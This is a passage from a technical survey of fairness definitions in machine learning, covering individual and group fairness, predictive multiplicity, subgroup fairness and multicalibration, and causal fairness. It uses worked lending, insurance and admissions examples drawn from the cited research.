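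The compromise prevents the self-fulfilling prophecy, but it isn't the most profitable way to meet the same guarantees. If Green high scorers had an 84% chance of approval and Green low scorers 24%, the approval rates and the average violation would stay the same, and the lender would earn about 202. Blue high scorers, whose chance would still be 60%, could then complain as well.

### What group corrections do to individuals

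Designers usually correct for group gaps without any such protection for individuals. In *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (2024), Small, Sokol and colleagues examined how the randomized equalized-odds correction treats people in the 2003 credit-score data that Hardt and colleagues used. The correction gave every white applicant within a range of scores a 50% chance of a loan. An applicant with a score of 25 had the same chance as one with 49.5, despite being 6.6 times as likely to default. An applicant with a score of 24.5 had no chance, though they were only 1.03 times as likely to default as the applicant with 25.

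An ordinary cutoff creates an even bigger jump, from no chance to certainty. The correction adds a wide range of scores in which a better score doesn't help. Small and colleagues replace this flat range with a curve that rises with the score. The person with a score of 49.5 is then 2.6 to 5.25 times as likely to get a loan as the person with 25, depending on the curve, and accuracy changes by less than 0.02 percentage points.

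This repair works only within groups, because Small and colleagues assume that people from different groups are never similar. A smoother curve cannot close the gap that equalized odds creates between Blue and Green high scorers. The curves can also be steep. With the simplest curve, one extra point on the credit score can raise a Black applicant's chance by up to 22 percentage points.

A decision can also depend on something unrelated to the applicant, such as the random choices often made in training a model. Two equally accurate models can give different predictions for the same person, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, trained models to predict students' performance, changing only the random seed, the number that starts the computer's sequence of random choices. The models' predictions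 mostly matched. After a correction towards equalized odds, the gaps between groups shrank and accuracy fell slightly, but the predictions differed much more from model to model. They were still consistent for about half of the students, but for 20% they were comparable to a coin flip.

An extra requirement can leave more room for disagreement. Long and colleagues explain this with a simple case in which one cutoff is the most accurate but its error rates differ too much between groups. The best cutoffs that meet the requirement are equally accurate and lie on either side of the original cutoff. The designer now has two best rules instead of one, and they give different decisions for everyone between the two new cutoffs.

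Models can have good overall accuracy in each group and still disagree about every individual. Suppose five lenders each misjudge a different fifth of the applicants in each group. All five are 80% accurate in both groups, yet for every applicant, one lender's decision differs from that of the other four. Long and colleagues prove that such sets of models can exist for any data, but not that ordinary training produces them.

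*When mitigating bias is unfair* (2023) also reports that bias-corrected models with similar performance affect different individuals, even between two runs of the same method. Inconsistent predictions can also be more common for some groups. In *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024), equally good toxicity classifiers disagreed about 68% of online comments mentioning Muslims. In a dataset of face images, Asian people were twice as likely as people in any other racial group to receive inconsistent predictions.

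Long and colleagues recommend averaging the scores of many models. They prove that the probability that two such averages disagree drops exponentially as the number of models grows. Averaging makes the decision repeatable, but a student on whom the models split evenly will probably still be close to the cutoff.

### Binns's argument

All these conflicts assume we already know who is similar to whom. Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that statistical and individual definitions don't rest on different principles. The important question is why we think the groups differ, and both kinds of definition can express whichever answer we give.

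Binns imagines a bank whose records show women repaying less often than men. Clerks may have been more lenient with men who paid late, and women may more often have been single parents with unpredictable expenses. A bank that considers these causes unjust can require equal approval rates, or it can adjust women's records before comparing them with men's. Under either policy, a man may complain that a woman with a worse record got a loan he was denied, and the bank would answer that the records understate what women deserve. If the bank instead thinks the gap reflects personal choices, it can compare the raw records or require calibration.

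| Assumed cause of the gap | Individual definition | Statistical definition |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Metric based on raw features | Calibration within groups |
| Unjust structures | Metric adjusted for group | Statistical parity |

Binns argues that the real disagreement is between the rows, not the columns. Binns also denies that metric fairness treats people as individuals in any deep sense, since it still judges them by a fixed list of features. Someone who thinks every case should be judged on its own may have to reject automated decisions altogether.

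The rows correspond to two worldviews that Binns takes from Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian. A college might care about applicants' self-control but have only their answers to a survey. Under "what you see is what you get", the survey preserves the real differences between applicants. Under "we're all equal", the groups have the same underlying qualities on the whole, and any gap in the survey comes from structural bias. Treating people with similar answers similarly makes sense on the first view, and equal admission rates make sense on the second. The college can't determine from the survey which view is right, because it never observes self-control directly.

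The earthmover theorem supports part of this argument. If the groups are equal, the distance between them under a correct metric is zero, and metric fairness guarantees parity. If the scores are right, the distance is 0.24, and parity requires either a lottery or unequal treatment of people who are alike. So Binns is right that the conflict depends on the metric. But anyone who accepts the raw scores as the measure of similarity and still wants equal approval rates faces a real conflict. They need not be confused, since they might want equal rates for their effects on society.

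Adjusting the metric is also harder than it sounds. Suppose our lender adds 0.24 to every Green score, which makes the groups' average scores equal. The closest high and low scorers are then a high-scoring Blue applicant at 0.8 and a low-scoring Green applicant at 0.44, who are 0.36 apart. The lender could therefore satisfy the adjusted metric by giving every high scorer a 36% chance of approval and every low scorer none. It would then approve 21.6% of Blue applicants and only 7.2% of Green applicants.

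To guarantee parity, the adjustment has to match the whole distribution of scores, not just the average. In the lending example, it would have to treat half of Green's low scorers as equal to Blue's high scorers, but the scores give no basis for choosing which half. Fair affirmative action avoids this choice by giving all of Green's low scorers the average of the two treatments.

The two definitions in the same row aren't interchangeable either. A lender can redline by neighbourhood and still satisfy calibration, but not a metric based on the raw scores. Many people will hold a view between the two rows, which Binns describes as ends of a spectrum. For example, if only half of the recorded gap in repayment is real, parity overcorrects and the raw metric undercorrects.

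### When the two are compatible

A lottery always satisfies both definitions. In *On the (In)Compatibility Between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, Xu and Strohmer (2024) therefore examine only the predictions that satisfy parity while staying as close as possible to the original ones, and check whether these also treat similar people similarly.

The closest predictions depend on a person's rank within their own group. Suppose a college has equal numbers of men and women and predicts their future grades. The method takes the man and the woman at each percentile and gives both the average of their predictions. People with the same rank in their group get the same result, but a man and a woman who started with the same prediction may get different ones.

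Xu and Strohmer prove that this violates metric fairness whenever the original predictions differ between groups and the metric ignores group membership. The result holds even if the metric allows large differences in treatment for small differences between people, because two people at distance 0 must still be treated the same. Closing only part of the gap causes the same violation, as does adding random noise to the results if the noise has the same distribution in both groups.

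Group parity and similar treatment are easier to reconcile if the individual condition is relaxed, so that people who start within ε of each other only have to end up within δ. If the adjustment for parity moves nobody by more than L, two such people end up at most ε + 2L apart, so full parity is compatible with the relaxed condition whenever δ is at least ε + 2L.

For example, suppose two equally large groups have predictions with the same spread but averages 0.24 apart. The method raises every prediction in the lower group by 0.12 and lowers every prediction in the higher group by 0.12. With ε = 0.05, full parity is possible if δ is at least 0.29. If δ is only 0.17, the college can still close half of the gap. But under full parity, two people from different groups with identical original predictions can end up 0.24 apart, which the relaxed condition allows and metric fairness forbids.

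### Methods that combine the two

Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, review 16 works that address both group and individual fairness, including those by Dwork and colleagues and by Binns. They conclude that the two are mathematically incompatible except in trivial cases, but note that some researchers attribute the conflict to biased data or to the way people apply the definitions. The most common approach is to train a model with one penalty for gaps between groups and another for treating similar people differently.

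In *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures*, Dentcheva and Tian (2026) present a later method that penalizes differences in the groups' risk of misclassification. They say that it provides individual fairness within each group, just as fair affirmative action preserves metric fairness within each group.

The evidence on how well such methods work is still narrow. Nine of the 16 works in the review use the same dataset, Adult, and only 56% of the methods have publicly available code. Benítez-Peña and colleagues also found little guidance on how much weight to give each penalty or how to fit the weights to legal and social requirements.

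## Protecting many overlapping subgroups

Even a method that combines group and individual penalties checks only the groups its designers listed. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) shows that checking only those groups can guarantee little.

 

Suppose that race and sex are independent, that half of the people in every combination truly have the outcome, and that a classifier marks as positive exactly the Black men and the white women. With 200 people in each combination, its false positives are:

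| | Without the outcome | Marked positive anyway | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| Black women | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| White men | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| White women | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| All Black people | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| All white people | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| All men | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| All women | 200 | 100 | 50% |

The false negative rate is also 50% for both races and both sexes, so the classifier satisfies equalized odds for race and for sex. But if a positive label means detention, it detains every Black man and every white woman who would not have reoffended. This is subset targeting again, but checking race and sex separately doesn't reveal it. The problem is related to intersectionality, the way different kinds of discrimination can compound for people in several protected classes. Subset targeting can also arise by accident, and Kearns and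 colleagues found similar violations when they applied standard learning methods to real data.

### Large families of groups

The list of protected groups grows quickly if the remedy is to add every combination, such as Black men and white women. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 groups if every group specifies all ten, and 59,049 if a group can leave some attributes open, as "Black women" leaves age open. Protecting every possible set of people is infeasible, as it was for calibration.

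Kearns and colleagues choose something in between, protecting every group that a simple rule can pick out from the protected attributes, such as a combination of attributes or a weighted sum above some cutoff. The family of groups can be infinite, but its VC dimension must be limited. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of people that the family can divide in every possible way. Limiting it makes it less likely that some group will look mistreated by chance.

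Their definition, subgroup fairness, multiplies the size of each group by the gap it faces. For false positives, every group in the family must satisfy

(share of the population in the group and without the outcome) × |group's false positive rate − overall rate| ≤ γ

In the example, Black men without the outcome are one-eighth of the population, and their false positive rate is 50 percentage points above the overall rate, so the product is 0.0625. The versions for approval rates and false negative rates work the same way.

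The weighting is there because a small group's rate in a sample is mostly noise, but it also weakens the protection. Suppose our lender must meet the false negative version with γ = 0.01. If a subgroup contains only 20 of the 2,000 applicants who would repay, the lender can refuse all 20.

### Auditing as prediction

With a few groups, an auditor can calculate the rate for each one. When there are too many, the auditor can try to predict the classifier's decisions from the protected attributes alone. In the example, using race alone or sex alone predicts half of the decisions correctly, which is no better than guessing. But the rule "positive if a Black man" predicts 75% correctly, so the auditor has found a group that the classifier treats differently. To audit false positive rates, the auditor does the same using only people without the outcome. The auditor doesn't need to see the classifier's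 other features, which may be proprietary.

Kearns and colleagues prove that this kind of auditing is equivalent to weak agnostic learning. The task there is to find a rule that predicts the labels at least somewhat better than guessing whenever some rule in a given family does clearly better than guessing. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient method always succeeds, even for simple combinations of attributes.

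That is a worst case, and ordinary methods such as logistic regression often learn good rules anyway. The equivalence holds for each dataset separately, so a method that can learn the decisions on a given dataset can also audit them. If the auditor finds a mistreated group, anyone can check the finding by calculating the group's rate, but an audit that finds nothing may only mean that the method was too weak.

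### A game between learner and auditor

To train a classifier that satisfies the definition, Kearns and colleagues use the same kind of game as in average individual fairness, with groups in place of people. In each round, the auditor penalizes the largest violation by any group, and the learner then refits the classifier. If that group's false positive rate is too high, the learner's penalty for a false positive rises inside the group and falls slightly outside it. The final classifier chooses at random among those from all the rounds.

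In one version, the learner adds random noise to the costs. Kearns and colleagues prove that this version gets close to the most accurate fair classifier in a reasonable number of rounds, provided both players can solve their own prediction problems. For their experiment, they used a simpler version in which each player responds to the average of the other's past moves. This simpler version is guaranteed to converge only in the limit.

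The experiment used the Communities and Crime dataset, which describes 1,994 American communities with 122 features. The task was to predict which communities were in the top 30% for violent crime. Eighteen features counted as protected, including the population shares and incomes of different racial groups and the racial makeup of the police. The groups were all those that a weighted sum of these 18 features could define.

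Always predicting low crime would be wrong about 30% of the time. The game produced classifiers ranging from one with an error of about 21% and no unfairness that the auditor could find to one with an error of about 12% and an unfairness of 0.025. With an unfairness of 0.025, the false positive rate for low-crime communities in some group could still differ from the overall rate by 25 percentage points if those communities made up 10% of the data.

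Kearns and colleagues measured error and unfairness on the same communities they used for training. Their theory covers new data, but a useful guarantee would require a much larger sample. The VC dimension is 123 for the learner's rules and 19 for the groups, which sum to 142, and the data contain 1,994 communities. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on the difference between measured and true unfairness is √(142/1,994), or about 0.27, more than ten times the largest unfairness in that range. The experiment therefore shows that the game can be played in practice, but not that its results would hold for other communities.

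### Correcting scores one group at a time

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, independently applied the same idea to scores. Calibration within two groups allowed our lender to redline by neighbourhood. Multicalibration requires scores to be approximately calibrated within every group in a large family. The algorithm for achieving it is simple:

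1. Start with any scores, such as 0.5 for everyone.
2. Find a group in the family whose members at some score level have an average score too far from their repayment rate. Skip sets of people that are too small.
3. Shift those people's scores by the difference.
4. Repeat until no such set is left.

Suppose the lender starts with its neighbourhood scores, 0.59 for Hillside and 0.29 for Riverside, and the family includes the original high scorers and the original low scorers. The algorithm makes four corrections:

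| People corrected | Number | Old score | New score | Squared error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low scorers in Hillside | 350 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 53.2 |
| High scorers in Riverside | 150 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 39.0 |
| High scorers in Hillside | 650 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 28.7 |
| Low scorers in Riverside | 850 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 6.9 |

The last column shows the squared difference between each person's old score and their true chance of repaying, summed over the people corrected. After the fourth correction, everyone is back to the accurate score of 0.8 or 0.2.

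When groups overlap more, correcting one can introduce errors in another, so the algorithm may have to return to a group it has already corrected. It still eventually stops, because shifting n people by the right amount δ always reduces the total squared error by nδ². If everyone starts at 0.5, the average squared error is at most 0.25. If each correction moves at least 1% of people by at least 5 percentage points, it reduces that average by at least 0.000025, so there can be at most 10,000 corrections.

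For the same reason, multicalibration barely reduces accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that any predictor can be made multicalibrated with little or no increase in squared error, and that large corrections improve the scores. Equalizing error rates across many groups has no such guarantee. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues suggest that the case against equal error rates may be stronger when there are many groups, since each can have its own distribution of risk.

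One example is a company that predicts genetic disorders. Tay-Sachs disease is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population, so lowering their predicted risk to equalize error rates would make no sense. But the company shouldn't base its prediction on ancestry alone. Multicalibration requires the company to look for differences in risk within both populations.

Finding a miscalibrated group is again as hard as weak agnostic learning. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) reports that estimating how far given scores are from multicalibration can be computationally harder than learning multicalibrated scores. A regulator checking a lender's scores can therefore face a harder computational problem than a lender producing multicalibrated ones.

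### Similar subgroups, similar treatment

Metric fairness can also be averaged over subgroups, without anyone having to write down the whole metric. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (Kim, Reingold and Rothblum, 2018) proposes a version in which a panel of experts judges how different the two people are in each of a random sample of pairs. The judgments can be noisy as long as they are right on average. The definition uses a large family of sets of pairs and requires that, in each set, the average difference in treatment exceed the average distance by at most a small tolerance.

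The protection depends on which sets are chosen. Suppose the metric is the difference in scores and the only set contains every pair of a Blue and a Green applicant. In 56% of these pairs, one person is a high scorer and the other a low scorer, with scores 0.6 apart, so the average distance is 0.56 × 0.6 = 0.336. A lender could give every Blue applicant a one-third chance of a loan and every Green applicant none, and it would pass because the average difference in treatment, one-third, is below 0.336. Yet Blue low scorers would have a better chance of a loan than Green high scorers. The lender would fail if the set of these pairs in which both people are high scorers were added, because the average distance there is 0 and the average difference in treatment is still one-third.

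If the pairs in a set are close together on average, most of them individually get something like metric fairness. For example, with an average distance of 0.01 and a tolerance of 0.01, the difference in treatment exceeds the distance by at most 0.2 for at least 90% of the pairs. The experts don't need to know in advance which sets have pairs that are close on average.

This method assumes nothing about the metric's form, unlike the one Gillen and colleagues propose for an unknown metric, but it needs many judgments. For a million sets, each containing at least 5% of the pairs, and a tolerance of 0.05, the bound is roughly 110,000 pairs, ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors, compared with 1,000 pairs in Shah's study of similarity. The bound grows with the logarithm of the number of sets, so squaring the number of sets only doubles it. Kim and colleagues prove that this logarithmic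 growth is unavoidable unless the predictions are nearly useless. Their results are purely theoretical.

They also suggest that a regulator could combine a metric based on credit scores with one that treats the top percentiles of each group alike, and adjust the weights according to how much correction it wants.

### Is the correction worth the data?

Ordinary training may already do much of what the multicalibration algorithm does. Training is usually designed to reduce prediction error, and every correction to a miscalibrated group reduces squared error. A well-trained model that is flexible enough to make these corrections itself should therefore have few left to make. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) develops this idea for neural networks. However, Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026) point out in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*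 that the result doesn't specify which groups a network of a given size will cover.

Correcting a finished model also uses data that the model could otherwise have learned from. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, tested whether the correction justifies setting that data aside. They ran 40,000 experiments with ten models on eight datasets, using groups such as college graduates over 40. For a fair comparison, they trained the uncorrected models on the extra data too. Models that were well calibrated overall tended to be relatively well multicalibrated without correction. On some tasks, according to Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, even a standard calibration method such as isotonic regression, which does not use group membership, did better than setting data aside for multicalibration. Isotonic regression replaces the scores with a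 rising step function fitted to the outcomes.

Later tests have had mixed results. In *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025), one model predicts from census data whether people have a laptop. Isotonic regression reduced its multicalibration error from 0.047 to 0.032, but Platt scaling, another standard method, raised it to 0.41 and also made the model's overall calibration much worse. In *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025), the uncorrected model sometimes had little error to correct, but corrections generally reduced the error further. A lender should therefore measure its model's errors across subgroups before holding back training data to correct them.

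Part of the difficulty is that the usual algorithms round scores into bins at every iteration, and each bin must contain enough people. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon analyze an alternative from Tax and colleagues, in which each new model receives the previous model's score as an extra feature, so the scores need rounding only once, at the end. This doesn't necessarily reduce the data required, because the new models have to be more complex.

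### Who chooses the groups?

Someone still has to choose which family of subgroups to protect. Kearns and colleagues define subgroups using only protected attributes. Chouldechova and Roth ask whether this is enough, since an innocuous feature such as clothing style, combined with race or gender, might define a group that needs protection. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead include any sufficiently large group that a simple computation can identify, whether or not the attributes are sensitive. They see a legal advantage in this, because it doesn't single out sensitive groups for special treatment.

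In the redlining example, the neighbourhood scores would already be multicalibrated if the family contained only Blue, Green, the two neighbourhoods and their combinations. The corrections above were possible only because the family also included the original high and low scorers. If the lender had never collected the information behind the original scores, no choice of family could have separated the high scorers from the low scorers.

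The guarantee still applies only to averages within the chosen groups. Suppose the lender gives ten Green high scorers a score of 0.2 for no reason. Adding them to Green's 800 low scorers raises the repayment rate at that score only from 20% to 20.7%. The ten are also too few to check as a separate group if the algorithm skips sets smaller than 1% of the population. The lender refuses all ten loans, although eight would be expected to repay.

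### What small groups cost

Checking smaller subgroups would require more data. If a subgroup makes up 1% of applicants, a lender would need records on about 40,000 applicants to get the 400 members needed for an estimate accurate to within five points. With only 2,000 applicants, it would have 20 members of the subgroup, and its estimate could easily be off by 20 points.

The amount of data needed depends much less on the number of groups than on their size and the precision required. In Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' original bound, squaring the number of groups roughly doubles the data needed, while halving the size of the smallest group multiplies it by about 2.8 and halving the permitted error multiplies it by about 45.

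*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows how the minimum number of examples needed for multicalibration grows as the permitted error, ε, shrinks, under a common measure of error. Ignoring logarithmic factors, multicalibration needs about 1/ε³ examples if the number of groups can grow as ε shrinks, compared with 1/ε² for ordinary calibration, so halving the error takes eight times as much data instead of four. For a fixed list of groups, the rate is still 1/ε², because the lender can use the average outcome for each pattern of group membership. But k groups can produce as many as 2ᵏ patterns, so this method helps only when the list is short.

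This measure weights each group's error by its size, as subgroup fairness does. With ε = 0.01, a group that makes up 1% of the population satisfies the condition whatever scores its members get. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues measure the error relative to the group's size. This protects small groups better, and it is why their bound grows as the smallest group shrinks.

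## What the statistics cannot show, and the causal definitions

Checking more subgroups can reveal more about a classifier, but every check still compares decisions, outcomes and group membership. Hardt and colleagues show that two lenders can match on all of these even though most people would judge their methods very differently. Causal definitions are meant to capture this difference, and they depend on what would happen if people's group membership, or something it affects, were different.

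### Two lenders with the same statistics

Suppose the scores in the lending example measure wealth, and an applicant's chance of repaying depends only on wealth. One lender approves wealthy applicants regardless of group, which gives the usual 600 approvals in Blue and 200 in Green.

A second lender works in a world where repayment depends on group and wealth plays no part. It sees each applicant's group and payment record. Records reflect repayment in the same way in both groups:

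| Payment record | Share of repayers | Share of defaulters |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 50% | 5.9% |
| Mixed | 35.7% | 21.4% |
| Weak | 14.3% | 72.7% |

Because more people repay in Blue, a mixed record means a 68% chance of repayment there and a 44% chance in Green. If a default costs as much as a repaid loan earns, the second lender does best to approve Blue applicants with strong or mixed records, but Green applicants only with strong ones. It then makes 480 good loans and 120 bad ones in Blue, and 160 good and 40 bad in Green, the same as the first lender. The two lenders therefore either both meet or both fail any criterion that uses only decisions, outcomes and groups.

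Hardt and colleagues prove a stronger version, in which both lenders use the best possible score. The group variable A and the outcome Y are each either 1 or −1, and Y = 1 means repayment. The two groups are equal in size.

| | Group as a proxy | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Who repays | 88% of group 1 and 12% of group −1 | Depends only on wealth, with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2X₃)) |
| Features | X₁ = A, such as languages spoken at home; X₂ = Y + random noise, such as financial activity | X₃, wealth, which is higher on average in group 1 |
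| Best score | X₁ + X₂ | X₃ |
| Best score under equalized odds | X₂ | X₃ − A |

They choose the distribution of wealth in each group to match the distribution of X₁ + X₂. A given score also corresponds to the same chance of repayment in both scenarios. In the first scenario, the odds of repayment in group a are e^(2a) before the lender sees anything else. If the person's score is r, then X₂ is r − a, and this evidence multiplies the odds by e^(2(r − a)). The odds become e^(2r), which does not depend on the group and equals the odds for someone with wealth r in the second scenario.

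A score of 0.5, for example, means a 73% chance of repayment in both scenarios. In the first, one person with this score might be in group 1 with a poor X₂ of −0.5, and another in group −1 with a good X₂ of 1.5. They have the same score only because it adds a point for being in group 1 and subtracts a point for being in group −1. In the second scenario, two people with this score are equally wealthy.

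Correcting for equalized odds makes the first scenario seem fairer, because it removes the profiling and leaves a score based only on the person's own financial activity. It makes the second seem less fair, because it takes a point from every member of group 1 and gives one to every member of group −1, so equally wealthy people get different scores. Seeing the features doesn't help unless the auditor knows what they mean, because X₃ could be the sum of X₁ and X₂. Hardt and colleagues therefore present their criteria as a way to find possible problems for people to investigate, not as proof that a system is fair or unfair.

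### Causal diagrams

A causal diagram records what an auditor would need to know. An arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first can change the second. For the two lenders, the diagrams are:

- **Wealth:** group → wealth → repayment, and wealth → decision.
- **Payment record:** group → repayment → record → decision, and group → decision.

In the second diagram, "repayment" stands for a person's underlying reliability, which also shows in past payments. An intervention that gave Green applicants money would make more of them repay if the first diagram is correct, but not if the second is.

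### Counterfactual fairness

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. For someone with features x in group a, and any other group a′, the condition is

P(D(a) = 1 | X = x, A = a) = P(D(a′) = 1 | X = x, A = a)

where D(a′) is the decision the person would have received as a member of a′. Both sides describe the same person, so the condition doesn't compare that person with anyone else.

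Calculating D(a′) requires equations for how each variable depends on its causes, including unobserved background factors, U. Kusner and colleagues illustrate this with a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and like red cars. Drivers of one race also like red cars more, but are no more aggressive than anyone else. To put numbers on this, let A be 1 for that race and 0 for others, let U be aggressiveness, and let a driver's taste for red cars be X = 2A + U. The driver's expected claims are $100 × U. For a driver with A = 1 and X = 5, the calculation has three steps:

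1. **Abduction:** infer the background factors from what we know about the driver. Since 5 = 2 + U, U is 3.
2. **Action:** change A to 0 and leave U as it is.
3. **Prediction:** recalculate everything that depends on A. The driver's taste for red cars falls to 3.

Suppose half the drivers belong to each race, and U has an average of 3 and a variance of 1. The best straight-line prediction of claims that doesn't use race is then $100 + $50X. This driver pays $350 but would have paid $250 as a member of the other race, although expected claims are $300 either way. An insurer that also uses race would predict $100X − $200A, which is $300 in both cases. In this example, ignoring race causes the unfairness, and the insurer has to use race to remove it.

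The background factors are usually uncertain, so abduction assigns probabilities to a range of possible values. Kusner and colleagues applied the method to a survey of 21,790 American law students. They assumed that an unobserved factor, "knowledge", affects college grades, admission test scores and first-year law grades, and that race and sex also affect all three. Predicting first-year grades from knowledge alone gave a typical error of 0.929, compared with 0.894 for a model that left out race and sex and 0.873 for one that included them. In simulations, changing a student's race shifted the predictions of the other two models, while changing sex made little difference. But the simulations relied on the assumed causes, so they could not test whether those assumptions were right.

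Counterfactual fairness protects each person, as individual definitions do, but uses a causal model instead of a similarity metric. It belongs to neither the statistical nor the individual family. It also differs from comparing a Blue and a Green applicant with the same score, because an applicant's score might have been different in the other group. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) notes that counterfactual and individual fairness would be indistinguishable if we changed only the protected attribute and ignored its effects on other features.

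Both lenders violate the definition, so it does not distinguish between them. Some Green applicants would have been wealthy had they been Blue, so the first lender would have approved them. The second lender would have approved Green applicants with mixed records had they been Blue. To accept one lender and reject the other, we have to decide which effects of group membership are acceptable.

### Fair and unfair paths

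*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) calls a variable "resolving" if group membership affects it in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. A decision shows unresolved discrimination if any chain of arrows leads from group to decision without passing through a resolving variable. If wealth is resolving, the first lender passes. The second fails because an arrow runs directly from group to decision.

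Kilbertus and colleagues use the scenarios from Hardt and colleagues to prove that no purely statistical criterion can, in general, detect unresolved discrimination. The proof relies on effects that cancel exactly. If we could assume that such cancellation never happens, data on the features would sometimes be enough to tell the diagrams apart. But Kilbertus and colleagues argue that exact cancellation is natural in designed predictors. The insurer's fair formula, for example, cancels the effect of race on X.

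The standard example of a resolving variable comes from graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants overall because women applied more often to competitive departments, but the gap disappeared within departments. If choice of department is a resolving variable, the overall gap is not evidence of discrimination.

Path-specific definitions apply the same judgment to whole chains of causes. *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) defines discrimination as an effect of the protected attribute along certain causal pathways. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a college that sees applicants' race and test scores. Race affects educational opportunities, which raise scores by preparing students for college and by giving them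 access to test coaching. The college might accept the effect of race on scores through preparation but object to the effect through coaching.

Suppose a score is 50 points per unit of preparation plus 20 per unit of opportunity. A student with 6 units of preparation and 2 of opportunity scores 340. Had her race been different, she would have had 9 units of preparation and 5 of opportunity, and would have scored 550. Changing race only along the coaching path raises her opportunity to 5 but leaves her preparation at 6, which gives a score of 400. Path-specific fairness requires that changing race along this path make no difference, on average, to whether applicants like her are admitted.

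Nabi and Shpitser fit a model of a "fair world" that stays close to the data but limits the unfair effect. New applicants still come from the unfair world, so their data must first be translated into the fair one. Nabi and Shpitser raise this difficulty, and *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) explains it. Chiappa's *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) instead corrects the affected features for each person. In the example, this would change the student's 340 to 400, which removes the effect of coaching and keeps the information about preparation.

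Kilbertus and colleagues also offer a definition based on the opposite presumption, that effects of group membership are acceptable unless they pass through a proxy, such as a name or a neighbourhood. A predictor shows no proxy discrimination if setting the proxy to a different value for everyone would leave the distribution of predictions the same. If moving to Hillside adds 10 points to a person's credit file, a lender could subtract 10 points from Hillside residents' files. It should not subtract the whole observed gap between the neighbourhoods, because part of the gap may reflect who lives there rather than the effect of living there.

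This condition concerns the population as a whole, so it is closer to the statistical family than counterfactual fairness is. Kusner and colleagues warn that a condition on average effects could hold even if half of the people faced strong discrimination and the other half strong favoritism. Researchers also don't agree on what a proxy is. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) surveys definitions based on statistical dependence, causal effects and intentions, and concludes that the term covers several related concerns.

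### Many models fit the same data

All of these definitions depend on a causal model, and data can only partly test such a model. Suppose that wealth determines repayment, as for the first lender, and that Blue and Green applicants have the same mix of background factors. Then 60% of people would be wealthy if they were Blue, and 20% if they were Green. These percentages do not determine what share of the Green low scorers would have been wealthy had they been Blue.

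| Assumption | Share |
|---|---|
| Being Blue never makes anyone poorer | 50% |
| A person's wealth as Blue is unrelated to their wealth as Green | 60% |
| Everyone who is wealthy as Green would be poor as Blue | 75% |

The last assumption is hard to believe, but all three fit the data. Even an experiment that assigned people to groups would not settle the question, because we could never observe the same person in both. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions are generally unfalsifiable and say we should treat them as provisional conjectures. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) adds that someone has to choose which counterfactual worlds to consider and what makes one close to ours.

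One response is to calculate the range of answers that fit the data. Here the range is 50% to 75%, so under the usual policy, a refused Green applicant would have had at least an even chance of a loan as Blue. The lender violates counterfactual fairness whichever assumption is right. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) develops this approach and applies it to measures such as the effect of race on a recidivism score through prior convictions. The range still depends on the diagram, and the calculation would be different if repayment depended on group and not on wealth.

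Other recent work reduces what the designer has to know. According to *FairPFN* (2025), the original version of counterfactual fairness requires full knowledge of the causal model, while a later framework by Plecko and Bareinboim only requires sorting the variables into a few standard roles. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) compares credit applicants from different groups who have similar finances, without using a causal model. It rejects changing only an applicant's race in the data, because race and zip code are correlated and the altered record may combine traits that rarely occur together. This check is practical, but it assumes that the financial features are legitimate, and the paper does not claim that its comparisons are true counterfactuals. As of August 2026, *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents counterfactual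 fairness as correcting for historical barriers only "within the assumed causal graph".

### Can race or sex be a cause?

Some statisticians hold that there is "no causation without manipulation", which would rule out race as a cause because nobody can assign a person a different race. Kusner and colleagues answer that "race" is shorthand for many narrower attributes, which we might be able to change one at a time even if not all at once. Experimenters already randomize the names on job applications, which changes the race that an employer perceives. Kilbertus and colleagues focus on proxies, such as names, because it is easier to say what changing a name would mean than what changing a person's race would mean.

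Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, make a different objection, which would stand even if race or sex could be manipulated. Causal diagrams assume modularity, meaning that we can change one arrow without changing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this assumption fails for social groups because many of the supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social category.

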